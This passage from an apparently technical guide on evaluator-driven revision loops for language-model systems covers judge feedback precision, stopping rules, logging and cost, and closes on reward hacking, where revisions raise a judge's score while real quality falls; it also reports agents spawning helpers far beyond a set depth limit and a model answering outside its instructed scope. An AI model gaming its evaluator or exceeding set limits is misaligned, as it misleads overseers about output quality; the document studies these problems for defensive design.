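| What the generator received | Requirements repaired | Requirements broken | Share met afterwards |
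|---|---|---|---|
| Report from a judge without the instruction | 90 | 331 | 70% |
| Only an order to revise | 98 | 56 | 87% |
| Names of failed requirements, from a judge with the instruction | 93 | 78 | 85% |
| Free text, from a judge with the instruction | 128 | 64 | 88% |
| Perfect defect list | 111 | 13 | 90% |

The repair counts in the last three rows are calculated from the net changes and the numbers broken. The judge without the instruction led to about as many repairs as the plain order to revise, but six times as many broken requirements. In the fix-and-break formula, the fix rate was roughly 35% in both cases, and the break rate was about 24% with the judge's reports and 4% without them.

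The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 broken requirements as faults. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the generator broke while editing something else.

Few deployed judges lack the whole instruction, so the researchers also tested a more realistic case on 300 of the responses. They showed the judge the user's request but removed the requirements on format, length and wording, as if a developer had put those in separate standing instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, and two repeats gave almost the same result. A travel company could make this mistake by showing its judge the traveller's message but not the company's rule on minimum connection times.

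When the judge was shown the instruction, its reports no longer did harm, but they helped little more than telling the generator to revise without a report. On the full set, the free-text reports raised the share of requirements met by 3.8 points, compared with 2.5 for the order to revise alone. A generator that still has the instruction can reread it and find some faults itself.

The judge's feedback helped even when the judge was given only some of the requirements. In a separate run on the 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell by 12 points when the judge was given none of them, rose by 4.2 when it was given a random 63%, and rose by 4.8 when it was given them all. Acting only on the most serious complaint from the judge that lacked the instruction cut the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8.

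### Three rounds instead of one

Repeating the cycle with bad feedback made the responses worse each time. On the same 300 responses, reports from the judge without the instruction lowered the share of requirements met from 85.1% to 73.1% in the first round, 70.6% in the second and 68.3% in the third. With the instruction, the judge's reports raised the share by 4.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third, to about 92.6%. With the perfect list, the share reached 93.1%.

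Simply telling the generator to revise raised the score by 5.9 points in the first round, more than the informed judge did, but the score had slipped to 89.9% by the end of the third. The informed judge's advantage therefore appeared only over repeated rounds, and it depended on pooling three verdicts for each response. With a single verdict, the loop ended at 87.4%, lower than when the generator was simply told to revise.

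### Question answering, arithmetic and a second judge

Kumar and colleagues repeated the one-round test on HaluEval questions, whose answers should agree with a supplied passage, and on GSM8K arithmetic problems. They later replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The table shows the change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points. The last two rows don't involve a judge, so they are the same for both judges.

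| What the generator received | Questions, Gemini | Questions, Haiku | Arithmetic, Gemini | Arithmetic, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report from a judge without the passage or problem | −3.7 | −7.3 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Report from a judge with it | +1.3 | +15.7 | −2.0 | +5.7 |
| Only an order to revise | −3.0 | −3.0 | −19.3 | −19.3 |
| Correct verdict that the answer is wrong | +4.7 | +4.7 | +3.0 | +3.0 |

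Both judges made results worse without the grounding material, although the losses on arithmetic were small enough to be due to chance. Haiku lowered the instruction-following results by 9.2 points when it didn't see the instruction and raised them by 7.1 when it did. Its results kept the same signs in two repeats. The value of an informed report evidently depends on the judge, since Gemini's reports on arithmetic lowered accuracy even when it saw the problem. Only about a fifth of its complaints there were right.

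On arithmetic, the order to revise led the generator to spoil 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a finished solution, unlike an instruction, gives the generator nothing to reread, so pressure to change something leads it to change a correct answer. Their explanation is an interpretation, but the result is a good reason not to send sound plans back with a request for improvement.

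### Comparing report formats

The researchers also kept the judge fixed and changed only the form of its report, again on 300 instruction-following responses.

| Report | Change in requirements met, in points | Satisfied requirements wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| None, only an order to revise | +5.9 | None |
| Score from 1 to 5 | +3.6 | A score names no requirement |
| Names of failed requirements | +1.3 | 60.5% |
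| Free text | +5.9 | 51.9% |
| Perfect defect list | +7.4 | 1.2% |

Giving the generator a score produced worse results than giving it no report. The judge gave the top mark to 192 of the 298 responses it scored, and a low mark didn't identify a fault for the generator to correct.

In these experiments, feedback that listed failed requirements gave the best results when a program supplied the list. It gave nearly the worst results when the judge supplied it, because the judge included so many requirements that the response already met. For the travel planner, rule checks should supply the names of failed requirements wherever they can.

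Free-text reports gained only as much as the order to revise, but any gain is surprising with a false-alarm rate of 52%. The generator had the instruction and may have ignored many of the complaints. The differences between formats are also small compared with the noise. Free-text reports gained 5.9 points in this run and 4.8 in another on the same responses.

### How much depends on report precision

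Kumar and colleagues conclude that the precision of a judge's reports matters more than the number of defects it finds. In their first experiment, the number of requirements repaired ranged only from 90 to 128, while the number broken ranged from 13 to 331.

A simple calculation shows why false complaints can cancel out the good ones. Let $p$ be the report's precision, $r$ the share of correctly reported defects that the generator repairs, and $s$ the share of false complaints that lead it to spoil something. Leaving side effects aside, acting on the report helps if

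$$pr>(1-p)s\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{s}{r+s}$$

If the generator repairs 80% of real defects and spoils something after 40% of false complaints, the report needs a precision above one third to do more good than harm. The judge in the earlier example had a precision of 64% when 20% of plans were faulty, so its reports would help a travel planner that weak. For a better planner, with only 5% of plans faulty, the judge's precision was 27%, and its reports would make the plans worse overall.

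The experimental evidence for this conclusion is weak. The researchers had predicted a different ordering of the reports on IFEval and were wrong. They noticed the link to precision afterwards, then predicted it for HaluEval and GSM8K and found it with Gemini as the judge. But each of those tests ranked only three reports, so chance alone would produce the predicted order one time in six. Part of the order was also guaranteed, because one of the three was the perfect report, which is sent only when the answer is wrong and so can't lead the generator to change a correct answer.

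Reducing false complaints didn't always help, either. When the researchers asked the judge whether the response met every requirement instead of whether it was good, its false-alarm rate fell from 55% to 41%, but the revised responses were no better.

The results with Haiku are even harder to explain by precision. On questions and arithmetic, its reports produced larger gains than the perfect verdicts, even though the verdicts were never wrong. The verdicts indicated only that an answer was incorrect, while Haiku's reports could also identify the mistake. Precision seems to limit how much damage a report can do, but how much the report can repair seems to be limited by the amount of useful detail it contains.

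### Short and long reports

More detailed feedback isn't always better. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) compared short and long versions of the same criticism of a translation. Seven small open models translated sentences from British and German parliamentary records in six language directions, and the same models judged the translations. Another model then shortened 29,400 of the judges' comments to less than half their original length on average, keeping the score, the main issue and the recommendation.

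One comment concerned a German sentence about heart disease. The short version contained the score of 75, the two mistranslated phrases with their correct meanings, and an instruction to revise them. The long version also explained what the translation got right and why the score was fair.

Short reports led to better revisions than long ones in all 42 combinations of translator and language direction. On an automatic measure of translation quality, revisions averaged 83.30 with short reports and 80.67 with long ones. But the unrevised translations averaged 83.46 on a larger set, so the short reports mostly avoided making translations worse. In a separate test on 2,700 translations, asking for a second version with no feedback raised quality by 0.39 points.

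The judges' comments may have been of little use, since the prompt asked only for a score and the model added comments without being asked. A judge with better instructions might write long reports that help. The study also used no human ratings of the revised translations.

When Liu and colleagues' rewriting model had to keep each comment close to its original wording, revisions based on the rewritten comments scored 1.87 points lower than revisions based on the untouched ones. The model also sometimes dropped quoted evidence and numbers. It is safer to have the evaluator write a short report directly than to have a model polish its reports afterward.

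### When the report is exact and the revision still fails

In Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, a tenth of the requirements remained unmet even with the perfect defect list. Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied this problem in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), letting 19 models revise their drafts up to eight times. After every draft, a program gave the model a complete and correct list of the remaining faults, with figures such as the current word count, the target and the number of words to add or remove. Some tasks required an exact number of words and certain phrases. Others required particular words, sometimes in set positions, or a set number of sentences with bans on certain words or limits on sentence length. Each group had 480 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks in which a model eventually met every requirement.

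| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

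The strongest models came close to perfect after several rounds, so exact feedback is enough for a good generator on tasks like these. GPT-5.6 Sol met the exact-length requirements in 5.2% of first drafts, 32.4% of drafts after one revision and 96.0% after four. A test that allows only one revision would badly underestimate the model.

Size predicted success poorly among the weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen3 32B, a model four times as large. To check that Llama hadn't just started from better drafts, the researchers gave pairs of models the same first drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than its partner's in all six comparisons. The gap was largest when both models started from drafts by GLM-4 9B, with Llama succeeding on 85.4% of the tasks and GLM-4 on 8.3%.

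A further test showed that some models fail to act on a correct report. The researchers took fixed texts and asked models to add or cut between 1 and 50 words. For every request they tested from cutting ten words to adding twenty, the median change by Qwen3 30B-A3B was zero words, even though the report contained the right number.

In most failed runs (79% to 90%, depending on the type of task), the model also repeated an earlier draft exactly. Among runs still unfinished after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts were much less likely to succeed, even after the researchers allowed for how far each draft was from the target.

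Deleting the earlier drafts and reports from the conversation can stop the generator from repeating a draft, but it may still fail the task. When Llama repeated a draft on exact-length tasks, deleting this history raised the chance of a new draft by 42 percentage points, but raised final success only from 10.8% to 21.7%. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more common.

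The wording of a correct report mattered too. On 60 tasks, Llama succeeded 83.3% of the time with the standard wording, 76.7% with a concise version and 65.0% with a structured one. Gemma 2 9B did equally well with the standard and concise versions and worse with the structured one. These results don't support a general rule that shorter or more structured reports work better, so a developer should test a few versions with the generator that will receive them.

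### Which earlier findings the newer models have overtaken

A year earlier, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Feedback Friction*. They gave five models up to ten attempts at each question in nine tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. After a wrong answer, the model received one of three kinds of feedback. The simplest was a statement that the answer was wrong. The second was the model's own critique of its answer, and the third was a critique by GPT-4.1 mini, both written with the correct answer in view. A filter hid the final answer if the feedback revealed it.

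Better feedback brought large gains in accuracy. With criticism from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But all five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback.

An automatic annotator sorted the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. On the four tests in the published breakdown, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. The label covers both a model that disregards a correction and one that lacks the skill to carry it out. On multiplication by hexadecimal rules, no model got above 20% after ten attempts, and lack of skill seems at least as likely an explanation as disregard for the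 correction.

On multiple-choice questions, though, models often returned to an option already identified as wrong. The researchers tried having the model produce 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed. This raised accuracy on every test they reported, but not to the target. They found no clear link between resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, how well known the subject was, or how many steps the problem needed.

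Leading models no longer always level off well short of what good feedback allows. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 difficult questions in subjects such as law and mathematics, then told them which checklist items their answers had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% by the fifth turn, a gain of 79.7 points, while Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7. Without that feedback, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at around 30%. The checklists came from reference answers or official marking criteria, so a failed item may have revealed part of what to write. But in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came even closer to perfect with reports that listed only the faults.

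These results don't show how current models would do on the tests in *Feedback Friction*, since adjusting a text to a word count is a different skill from finding a new proof or calculation. *Feedback Friction*'s findings on repetition and the value of detailed feedback have held up. Weaker models also still plateau, including some that companies sell today. Qwen3.7 Plus, for example, still failed more than half of the exact-length tasks after eight revisions.

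### Rules for the report

| Rule | Result behind it |
|---|---|
| Show the evaluator every requirement, including the developer's own, before it writes a report | Hiding the developer's requirements lowered the share met by 8 points |
| Send nothing back when no check has failed | An order to revise spoiled 69 of 265 correct arithmetic solutions |
| Leave out complaints that the evidence doesn't support | Of 331 broken requirements, the judge had wrongly reported 185 |
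| List what passed and ask the generator to keep it | The other 146 broke during edits to something else, though Kumar and colleagues didn't test this remedy |
| Identify the defect instead of sending only a score or a verdict | Scores did worse than no report, and Haiku's criticism did better than a correct verdict |
| Let rule checks name the failed requirements where they can | Such names gained 7.4 points when a program supplied them and 1.3 when the judge did |
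| Write briefly, and don't have another model rephrase the report | Short reports did less harm in all 42 of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, and light rephrasing cost 1.87 points |
| Try several wordings on the actual generator | Llama's success ranged from 65.0% to 83.3% with the same facts |
| Test the generator with perfect reports before improving the evaluator | With exact reports, average success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8% across 19 models |
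| Let code make mechanical repairs, such as correcting a total | Many models couldn't reach a word count even when they had the exact difference |

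## Running the revision loop

Even when given an exact report, the generator may return the same plan, a worse plan, or a plan with a new fault. An ordinary program, the controller, has to decide what happens next.

### The loop as an algorithm

For the travel planner, the controller can follow these steps:

1. The generator writes a plan.
2. The controller runs the rule checks. If any of them fails, it skips the judge and goes to step 5.
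3. The judge examines the plan and returns "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell". If the call breaks down or the reply is unreadable, the controller records an error and calls the judge once more.
4. If every check passes, the controller releases the plan and the loop ends.
5. The controller compares the plan with the best earlier version and keeps the better one. In a tie, it keeps the earlier one.
6. If the loop has reached its limit on rounds, if the generator keeps repeating itself, or if the judge still gives no usable verdict, the controller passes the best version to a person with a list of its known defects.
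7. Otherwise, the generator revises the best version using its feedback report, and the controller returns to step 2.

The rule checks run first because they take very little compute and can save a call to the judge. But some faults then surface late. The first Lisbon plan fails the budget check, so the judge wouldn't flag the steep walk until the second round. A team limited to a few rounds may prefer to run the judge every time and send both defects in one report.

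A "cannot tell" result goes to a person only if searching for the missing evidence and asking the traveller both fail to settle it. The person may find that no plan can meet the request, and then ask the traveller to raise the budget. The controller must never release a plan that fails the budget check, even if it is the best one found. AWS also lists a time-out as a way to end such a loop, which makes sense when a traveller is waiting at a screen.

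### When revision pays

The earlier formula for accuracy assumed that the system revises every output. In this loop it revises only the plans that the evaluator flags. Let $d$ be the detection rate and $q$ the false-alarm rate, and let the fix rate $f$ and the break rate $b$ now apply to flagged plans only. Accuracy after one revision is

$$a'=a(1-qb)+(1-a)df$$

Take 1,000 plans, of which 800 are sound, with $d=0.70$, $q=0.10$, $f=0.60$ and $b=0.30$. The evaluator flags 140 of the 200 faulty plans, and revision repairs 84 of them. It also flags 80 sound plans, and revision spoils 24. Accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86. If the false-alarm rate were 0.60, the evaluator would flag 480 sound plans, revision would spoil 144, and accuracy would fall to 0.74. Repairs and losses balance when

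$$q=\frac{(1-a)df}{ab}=\frac{0.20\times0.70\times0.60}{0.80\times0.30}=0.35$$

A developer should measure $b$ on flagged plans rather than reuse a value from a test of revision without evaluator feedback. When the evaluator flags a sound plan, its complaint is false, and a false complaint can do more damage than a neutral request to revise.

Revising a single flagged plan again helps on average only if the chance that the plan is already sound is below $f/(f+b)$, about 67% here. This threshold has the same form as the earlier one for report precision. With a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the chance that a flagged plan is already sound is 36%. With a rate of 0.60, it is 77%, and the system would do better to leave flagged plans unchanged.

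*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a stopping rule on this threshold. The rule collects eight votes from the judge on each answer, uses them to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and stops when another revision would probably do harm. The paper compares it with a simpler rule that works without this estimate and replaces the current answer only if a new one gets at least five more votes. The tests used small, older models on school mathematics. In the stress tests, mismatched prompts made revision harmful. The first column includes the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

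| Setting | No revision | Five forced revisions | Stopping rule | Five-vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable (0.39) | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, stress test (0.46) | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, stress test (0.03) | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 60.6 percentage points is the stopping rule's advantage over five forced revisions in the second row. Compared with no revision, the rule gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. It helped mainly by preventing revisions from lowering the score, and it failed to do that with the Llama judge, whose votes contained almost no information. The five-vote margin reduced the gain in the favourable setting but kept the score close to the unrevised one in the worst setting. This makes the margin a safer starting point for a team that has not yet measured its judge.

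### How many rounds

Much of the benefit of revision comes early. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small code models up to eight more attempts at programs that had failed their tests. The first two of these attempts produced 46% to 53% of the eventual gain.

Models differ in how much they gain from later retries, though. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, let models try 30 tasks that required specialist knowledge up to five times, with feedback after each failure. Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of its total gain on the first retry, while Claude Opus 4.7 made 33% of its gain then and was still improving on the last retry. These shares are rough, because the scores imply that they represent six of seven additional tasks solved for Gemini and five of fifteen for Claude. But they show that a limit of one revision would suit Gemini and lose much of Claude's gain.

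The travel planner's developers can use their logs to set the revision limit. If 120 plans pass after one revision, 30 more after two, and 2 more after three, they can decide whether those last two plans are worth a third round.

### Repeated outputs

A repeated plan will usually get the same verdict, so the controller should check for repeats before calling the evaluator again. In coding tests by Yen and colleagues, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed. The figure was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

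For travel plans, the controller should compare flight numbers, hotel identifiers, dates and routes, because two plans can describe the same €240 hotel in different words. It should also detect when the same check fails twice on the same evidence. Yen and colleagues describe an assistant whose instructions limited it to advice on side jobs. A user asked whether AI made painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered instead of declining. Despite feedback about this, each revision kept the argument and changed only the recommended job, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions. An automatic annotator found that 22% of 842 revisions satisfied none of the feedback.

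Showing the generator its failed attempt can cause this repetition. In Verma's tests, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% when the model received only the original task. After a repeat, the controller can therefore make a fresh start by sending the request and the requirements without the old plan. If that also fails, a person should step in. In the earlier experiments with deleted drafts, fresh starts produced variety more reliably than success.

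### Why the loop keeps the best version

The latest version is not always the best, since a revision can fix the reported defect and break something else. If a new hotel brings the Lisbon trip under €1,200 but, unlike the old one, has no lift, the next revision has to fix that.

Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, show that a keep-best rule can protect a revision loop from an evaluator that is far too strict. GPT-5.5 wrote its own judges from public documents, such as an airline's policy, and got a second attempt whenever they rejected its first. In one run the judges passed 6% of the airline tasks, although the agent succeeded on about two thirds. Under the keep-best rule, the second attempt replaced the first only if it passed or scored at least 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Success rose from 62% to 66% on the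 airline tasks and from 70.2% to 76.3% on telecom tasks.

A keep-best rule lowers $b$ in the formula, so the loop can tolerate more false alarms. The rule doesn't reduce the cost of second attempts, and these judges sent 56% to 100% of tasks back for one.

To compare two versions, the controller needs criteria ranked by importance. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) rank programs first by how many test cases they are valid on, then by score. The travel planner could rank plans first by how many gates they pass, then by the judge's score. Xu, Han and colleagues also show the generator the latest failed attempt beside the best one, so that it can avoid repeating the mistake.

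On one contest problem, its method scored zero in 9 of 18 runs because every later attempt in those runs built on a "best" program that had not passed a single test case. The controller should save a plan as a starting point only if some of it is worth keeping, and should start again if, for example, the plan has the wrong dates and an invented hotel.

### What an accepted plan costs

Suppose a first draft costs €0.03, a judge's verdict €0.01 and a revision €0.04, and a person spends €2 worth of time on each plan that the loop can't settle. The system allows one revision per plan and then judges the revised plan. Suppose also that the evaluator is as accurate on revised plans as on first drafts. The table uses the rates from the formula.

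| Per 1,000 requests | No evaluator | False-alarm rate 0.10 | False-alarm rate 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans revised | 0 | 220 | 620 |
| Plans released automatically | 1,000 | 930 | 608 |
| Faulty plans among them | 200 | 84 | 120 |
| Plans passed to a person | 0 | 70 | 392 |
| Cost of model calls | €30 | €51 | €71 |
| Model cost per accepted plan | €0.030 | €0.055 | €0.117 |
| Cost of people's time | €0 | €140 | €784 |

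Model calls cost little in every column, and most of the expense is people's time. At the lower false-alarm rate, the loop costs €161 more than having no evaluator and prevents 116 faulty plans, or €1.39 each. That is a good price for avoiding a trip that the travellers can't afford or manage. At the higher rate, the team pays €825 more to prevent 80 faulty plans, or about €10 each. Reducing false alarms would save this team far more than finding a cheaper judge.

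The assumption about revised plans is probably optimistic. A judge that wrongly flags a tram ride may flag it again in the next version, which would send a larger number of sound plans to people than the table shows.

### An evaluator that could not approve anything

The table also holds only if the evaluator works. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) describe an evaluator that had stopped working without anyone noticing. Their system searched for proofs of an open problem about error-correcting codes, which let two people communicate even when an adversary erases part of their messages. Three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Whenever the prover submitted a proof as complete, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had to approve it.

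Twelve attempts reached this stage, and none was approved. In ten of them, the Claude reviewer returned either an API error or no output that the program could read. The system recorded each failure as "not approved". Because approval had to be unanimous, those ten attempts could not have passed even with perfect proofs. The runs finished normally, and their records looked just like unanimous rejections.

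The evaluator could almost never approve anything because it treated errors as refusals and also required unanimity. Both rules are cautious, and the first is a sensible way to keep unchecked work from getting through.

A revision loop can also fail by never retrying, which can be just as hard to notice. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran Reflexion, which retries only when the model judges its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it attempted each question only once.

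A controller should therefore store "rejected", "cannot tell" and "error" as different results. After an error, it should keep the work and call the judge again, then turn to a different judge or a person, and send an alert if errors continue. In a programming test in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a judge chose among three candidate programs, and the system submitted nothing when the judge gave no usable answer. Submitting the first available program then would have raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 437 out of 500 at no extra cost. Submitting an unchecked program does no harm in a benchmark, but the travel planner should send an unchecked plan to a person.

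The proof reviewers also disagreed. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected, all of which claimed to solve the problem. With Gemini as its only reviewer, the system would have announced three solutions. No expert settled these cases, and a second Gemini review might also have caught any errors. Each reviewer's verdict is worth recording, since storing only "not approved" would hide split verdicts, which are good candidates for human labelling. Adding a second judge doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because judges often make the same errors.

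### What goes into memory

The proof system also kept a library of lemmas, small results that later attempts could reuse. A language model extracted them from proofs and reviews. Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 came from critiques of arguments that the reviewers had rejected.

One of these lemmas states that balancing two expressions gives $p=4/9$, "not 5/8". This was a correction to a particular argument in the review, but in the library it looked like an established result about the open problem. Of the 24 lemmas, 21 later appeared in answers to the prover, and 11.8% of the library's answers cited at least one. Most of those answers went to a run that had never reached the review stage, because the three runs shared a library. Xu, Zheng and Han didn't test whether these lemmas damaged later proofs, and a lemma taken from a critique may well be true.

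The travel planner could make the same mistake. A report on the Lisbon plan might read, "With two nights, the hotel costs €480." If the memory keeps only "the hotel costs €480", a later plan for four nights may use that price. A stored entry should include the plan it concerned, the verdict, the date, the evidence, and whether it is a fact, a correction or advice. Prices don't belong in memory, since the database has the current ones.

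Asgari and colleagues' system records how often success or failure followed the use of each lesson, and removes lessons that keep preceding failures. This is a good idea, but the system's own judges decide what counts as a success, so their mistakes can preserve a bad lesson. The benefit of the memory was also uncertain. Removing it lowered success by 6.4 points on average, but the results varied widely, and the system did better without memory in two of five repeats.

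Within a single loop, the generator should usually see its earlier attempts rather than a summary of them. When Yen and colleagues replaced the attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on medical questions and 7.2 points on research reports, but hardly changed on coding or on following detailed instructions. A reasonable exception is to remove the old plan for one fresh start after the generator repeats an output.

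### What to log and what to watch

For each round, the log should contain the plan, the result of every check, the evidence the judge received, the judge's full reply, the model and prompt versions, the cost, and the branch the controller took. It should also record later events, such as a complaint or a person's decision to overrule the judge.

| Sign of trouble | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
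| The evaluator approves nothing, or everything | A broken judge, an impossible rule, or a judge that always agrees | Read the raw replies and run a plan with a known verdict |
| Most errors come from one judge | A changed output format or an unreliable connection | Repair or replace it, and recheck the affected plans |
| Approvals rise with each round, but people find more faults | Revisions exploit the judge's mistakes | Lower the round limit and label a new sample |
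| Passed requirements often fail in the next version | The generator damages sound parts | Tighten the keep-best rule and protect the sound parts |
| Many plans reach the limit with the same defect | The generator can't make the repair, or no plan can meet the request | Test it with a perfect report and run the solver |
| People release most of the plans passed to them unchanged | Too many false alarms | Measure the false-alarm rate for each check |
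| Runs exceed a stated limit | The limit doesn't work on every route through the program | Stop the run in the controller and test each route |

The last of these also happened in the proof search. In the Gemini run, agents created helpers 108 levels deep, despite a limit of five.

A simple precaution is to send two test plans through the loop every day, one known to be sound and one known to be faulty. If the evaluator rejects the sound plan or approves the faulty one, the controller alerts the team. In the three-model review, a proof known to be correct would have exposed the fault as soon as the Claude reviewer failed.

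### A loop or more samples?

The money spent on a revision could instead pay for another first draft, so it isn't enough for a loop to beat a single draft. It should also beat repeated sampling, in which the generator writes several independent drafts and the system picks one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audits nine studies of systems whose agents exchange messages. The agents had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they lost their advantage when the competing model could draw several samples. *PACE* proposes crediting a system with a gain only if its competitor had at least as much of the resource being compared, such as tokens, money or time.

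The study by Xu, Han and colleagues, which compared repeated sampling with a revision loop, meets that standard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for 40 difficult optimisation problems, with 600,000 tokens (about four dollars) for each problem. Both methods could run their programs on five public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. Repeated sampling wrote a new program each time and submitted the best. The loop revised each program for up to six turns, using its scores, run times and error messages, and then started a new one.

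| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| Revision loop | 54 | 1,560 |

The loop tested far fewer programs but did better on 28 of the 40 problems. In a similar test with GPT-5.2, it led by 78 points. With Gemini 3 Flash, it led by only 25 points, and on ten newer contests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated sampling scored slightly higher (75.2 against 73.2 on a different scale).

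The evaluator in that study was code that ran tests. The best evidence on feedback written by a language model comes from Yen and colleagues, who gave five models the same number of attempts at tasks with detailed marking criteria.

| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements later repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with each attempt independent | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
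| A critique by a model that lacked the criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had them | 73.8% |

A critic that was given the marker's criteria produced twice as many repairs as one that wasn't. The uninformed critic helped no more than another independent attempt. The comparison controlled for the number of attempts but not the number of tokens, and the informed critic could reveal some of the marker's criteria. In a travel planner, the evaluator is supposed to reveal the traveller's requirements, since they don't need to be hidden.

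Weaker generators may not benefit even from good evidence. In Verma's coding tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of tasks when it simply tried again and 68.8% when it also saw its failed program and the test results. A model with 7 billion parameters did about equally well either way. Mirzaei found that models of these sizes did worse on mathematics when they criticised and rewrote their own answers than when they used the same number of tokens to generate new answers and chose the most common one.

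Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), feedback beat independent proposals for three of four recent models at roughly equal token use. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) found no clear advantage for an agent that diagnosed and repaired its work over one that generated five candidates and used the same validation tools to choose among them.

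Repeated sampling needs an evaluator too, because something has to choose among the drafts. A rule check can do this very well. When Yang and colleagues used public test cases to choose among the same three programs given to the judge, correct submissions rose to 453 out of 500, and the system avoided the cost of running the judge.

Whether the travel planner should sample new drafts or revise a failed one depends on why the draft failed. If each draft has an independent 80% chance of being sound, three drafts all fail only 0.8% of the time, so sampling is enough to deal with careless slips. But if an unusual request lowers that chance to 10%, all three fail 73% of the time, and a report that names the obstacle is more useful. The planner could therefore write two or three drafts, use the rule checks to discard the worst, and revise the best one that remains. To find out whether revision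 is worth the expense, the developers can run the same stored requests through this arrangement and through sampling alone, spending the same amount on each, and have people grade the plans without knowing which method produced them.

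## When the system learns to satisfy the evaluator

Revision and repeated sampling favour the plans that the evaluator rates highest. Some of those plans are good, but others get a high rating because the evaluator is wrong. A system that searches harder for high ratings finds more of these mistakes. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

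It can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose the judge misses 30% of faulty plans, and the generator can't repair a certain fault, so it only rewords the plan each time. If each verdict is independent, the chance that the faulty plan passes at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-0.7^n$$

If a judge wrongly approves 30% of bad plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one bad plan is 30% for one attempt, 66% for three and 83% for five. A real judge often repeats its verdict, so the chance would rise more slowly. But the loop stops as soon as a plan passes, so one mistaken approval lets a bad plan through even after many correct rejections.

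Quality can even fall while the score rises. Suppose the travel planner's judge gives too much credit for warm descriptions. The figures in this table are invented:

| Version of the Lisbon plan | Judge's score | Travellers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| A flat walk replaces Friday's steep one | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Warmer descriptions of each day | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Longer descriptions, with the tram times cut to make room | 9.1 | 6.2 |

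The first revision fixes a real fault, and the judge's and travellers' scores both rise. After that, the generator adds what the judge overrates and eventually removes something the travellers need. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would choose the last version, which the travellers like least.

The damage depends on what the system changes in response to the score. Revising one plan affects one trip, while rewriting the generator's prompt affects every later plan. Training the generator on the evaluator's verdicts changes the model itself, so the resulting behavior may appear in tasks the evaluator never judged.

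### Revising one output

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which reward hacking appeared within five rounds of revision. One copy of a model judged college application essays and another copy rewrote them. The researchers started with 23 essays by human applicants and ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. Three people rated each version, using the same criteria as the judge.

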